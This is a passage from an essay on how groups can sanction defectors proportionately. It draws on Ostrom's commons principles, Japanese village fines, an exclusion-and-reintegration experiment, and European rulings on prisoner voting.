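When cooperation was worth a lot, players who waited for a second defection did slightly better than those using tit-for-tat, and much better than those who never forgave. When it was worth little, always defecting was best. Waiting for a second defection therefore helps only in a group where most members gain a lot from cooperating. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a replication database, lists one later attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

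### Fines before banishment

In *Governing the commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) proposed eight design principles to describe what long-lasting communities had in common when they shared a forest, a pasture or an irrigation system. Three of them deal directly with rule-breaking. The people who watch for offences should be users of the resource or answer to them. Sanctions should start small and increase depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. Members need a quick, cheap, local way to settle disputes.

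Some of her evidence came from three Japanese villages that Margaret McKean had studied. The villagers owned mountain forests and meadows in common and opened them only on set dates. In most villages, "detectives" patrolled on horseback in pairs. They dealt with an occasional offender quietly, by demanding some cash and sake, which they could keep. The offender also lost whatever he had cut, and had to pay the village a fine to get his tools and horse back. Fines rose steeply for serious offences and for people who were slow to make amends. Villagers reserved ostracism and banishment for the worst cases.

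Small first penalties make mistakes less harmful, because an innocent villager loses a flask of sake rather than his home. They also give the group time to gather evidence. If the online market expelled only members who had failed three independent tests, it would still catch about 7 of its 10 defectors and would expel an honest member only about once in every eight times it tested everyone.

The irrigators of Valencia, in Spain, settle disputes cheaply in a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside a door of the cathedral. There are no lawyers, and anyone can watch. The presiding officer questions the people involved, and the court decides on the spot. The official in charge of the canal where the dispute arose takes no part in the decision.

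Ostrom drew these principles from communities that had lasted, and found that several failed or fragile ones lacked many of them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) compared successes with failures on a much larger scale. It reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 cases, though many cases lacked information on some of the principles.

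| Feature | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Sanctions rise by degrees | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |

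Graduated sanctions were associated with success, but accountable monitors were much more strongly associated with it. This makes sense, since even a small fine is unjust if a corrupt guard imposes it on people he dislikes.

These figures don't prove that the rules caused the success. Neighbours who already trust one another may find it easier both to look after a forest and to run a fair system of fines. A forest's condition can also affect which rules people adopt. Cox and colleagues mention a study of 95 Indian forests, where villages with guards had forests in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was in trouble. Frances Cleaver found that people in part of Zimbabwe would rather spend a long time reaching agreement than impose sanctions. Cox, Villamayor-Tomas and Arnold (2016) later answered a critic of their review in *Design principles in commons science*,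 and pointed out that researchers often compare case studies because collecting data on many communities at once is so hard.

### Letting people back in

A group can also limit the harm of mistaken expulsions by making expulsion temporary. Solda and Villeval (2020), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, studied how people behave when they return. The 208 participants in Lyon played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each member could take up to 20 units from a shared pot of 80, and each unit left in the pot earned every member 0.4 units. In most groups, two votes were enough to exclude someone, who then received only 10 units a round until returning automatically.

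Some groups could exclude people for one round, some for three, and some for one to three rounds, as the voters chose. Members took an average of 16.9 units in groups that couldn't exclude anyone, 10.1 with one-round exclusion, 5.0 with three-round exclusion and 7.3 when voters chose the length. Average earnings, counting the excluded members, were about the same in all four versions, so the threat of exclusion protected people who took little without making the group richer.

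When the length of exclusion was fixed, people returning after three rounds took about 4 units less than people returning after one. But when voters chose the length, people returning after two or three rounds took about 3 units more than those returning after one.

Many of those who returned wanted revenge. The table gives the percentage who immediately voted to exclude every other active member.

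| Length of exclusion | Fixed by the rules | Chosen by the voters |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 43% | 8% |
| Two rounds | Not used | 50% |
| Three rounds | 27% | 46% |

Solda and Villeval think people care what a punishment reveals about the punishers' intentions. When voters can choose between excluding someone for one round or three, that person may take one round as a warning and three as hostility. The difference in reaction may be partly due to voters giving the worst offenders longer exclusions. Still, a group that can choose the length has good reason to start with a short exclusion. If a longer one is necessary, members may resent it less when a published rule sets the length.

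Everyone in this experiment could see exactly what everyone else had taken. A person who was excluded by mistake would have a better reason to be angry when she returned, and the group would owe her an apology and what she had lost.

### Who decides what counts as defection?

One of the Japanese patrols found thirty people, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable plots in the closed forest. They believed the headman had set the opening date too late and that they would lose their crops if they waited. The village fined them, but had them give the money to the school instead of handing over the usual sake.

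This seems a wise response. The thirty had broken a rule, and if the village had ignored it, others might have gone in whenever they liked. But they were objecting to a decision, not trying to live off other people's restraint. (It may have helped that some of them were important people.)

A group needs to define defection by what members do, and to write the definition down before it has a particular culprit in mind. A villager who argues at a meeting that the date is wrong hasn't broken any terms. If the headman can call him a defector for saying so, the village may never find out whether he is right. The German court made a similar distinction when it held that a party ban is not a means of prohibiting views.

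Written rules don't help much if the judges profit from a conviction. When four players divided a pot, three of them could gain by expelling a fourth who had contributed everything she had. A majority vote would not protect her, since those three are the majority. Majorities can be hostile for other reasons, as in the cities where many players punished people who contributed more than they did. A group can reduce the temptation by setting aside an expelled member's share and letting outsiders judge. Members of a majority also have a selfish reason to be careful, since Oesterheld's warning about narrow exclusion rules applies to anyone who may one day be in the minority.

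### Should a wrongdoer lose his vote?

A group that takes away people's say as well as their access makes its mistakes harder to correct, because the people its rules hurt most can no longer vote to change them. Laws that bar prisoners from voting are a well-known example.

John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence in England for manslaughter, challenged the law that barred convicted prisoners from voting. The British government argued that prisoners had broken the social contract and so temporarily forfeited the right to take part in government. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Hirst by twelve votes to five. The court objected to a "general, automatic and indiscriminate" ban that treated a man serving a few weeks for a minor offence the same as a murderer, but it didn't hold that every prisoner must have a vote.

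In 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban despite the ruling. The next year, the European court accepted an Italian law that took the vote only from people with longer sentences or convictions for certain offences. In 2017 Britain announced that it would let prisoners on temporary release vote, a change that affected perhaps a hundred people. The Council of Europe, which supervises compliance with the court's rulings, closed the case in 2018. Scotland went further in 2020 and let prisoners serving a year or less vote in Scottish elections.

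The government's argument is the forfeiture theory again, but that theory justifies taking away someone's access better than it justifies taking away his say in decisions. The state locks up a burglar partly to keep him out of other people's houses. Voting gives him no chance to burgle anyone, and prisoners are too few to change many results. Losing the vote also has little to do with the term he broke. It would be easier to justify for someone who had bribed voters or stuffed ballot boxes, since he interfered with the vote itself.

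Supporters of a ban on prisoners voting can say that it expresses society's disapproval, and that someone who ignores the law shouldn't help to make it. That is a fair point about someone who rejects law altogether, but many prisoners don't, and some are in prison for breaking bad laws. Taking the vote from lawbreakers also gives lawmakers a way to get rid of opponents. In 1901 Alabama's constitutional convention took the vote from people convicted of certain crimes to keep black citizens from voting. The US Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1985 because of that purpose.

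### What if offenders exploit lenient rules?

All these safeguards also help agents who defect on purpose. If Rose retaliates only after two defections in a row, Bill can keep his cap every other week and never provoke her. He then averages 2.5 and she averages 1, which is no more than she would get if neither ever cooperated. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the best replies to their patient players were strategies that began by defecting. These would have earned up to about 5% more than the best cooperative strategy, though less than 1% more when cooperation was most valuable. Hardly anyone used them, but a professional thief or a well-designed program might.

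Rose can protect herself by remembering more than two rounds. If one move in eight goes wrong by accident, an honest partner will defect about 10 times in 80 rounds, and a partner who alternates will defect about 40 times. If she stops cooperating after 25 defections, she will almost never reject an honest partner. A cheat who knows her limit can stop at 24, but he then gets about 14 extra defections instead of 30. In Lyon, too, voters were harsher on people who had repeatedly taken more than the others.

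A record of offences is useless if offenders can return under new names, because every offence then looks like a first offence, and they can keep cheating while paying only the small first fine each time.

When rules are public, a cheat can work out how far he can go without being punished. A market can reduce this problem by publishing what it forbids and the penalties, but not when or how it checks. It should still show accused members the evidence against them so that they can respond to it. For example, a nurse accused because she trades at 3 a.m. could explain that she works nights.

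Patience is also a bad policy when a single offence does terrible harm. A village can let someone off with a fine for cutting poles too early, but it can't wait for a second offence from someone who poisons the well. Penalties should rise with the harm as well as with the number of offences, and a group may have to act before it has proof. It can suspend a suspect at once, hold a hearing within days before someone who didn't order the suspension, and compensate the suspect if the accusation is false. Compensation would also give the group a reason not to suspend people lightly.
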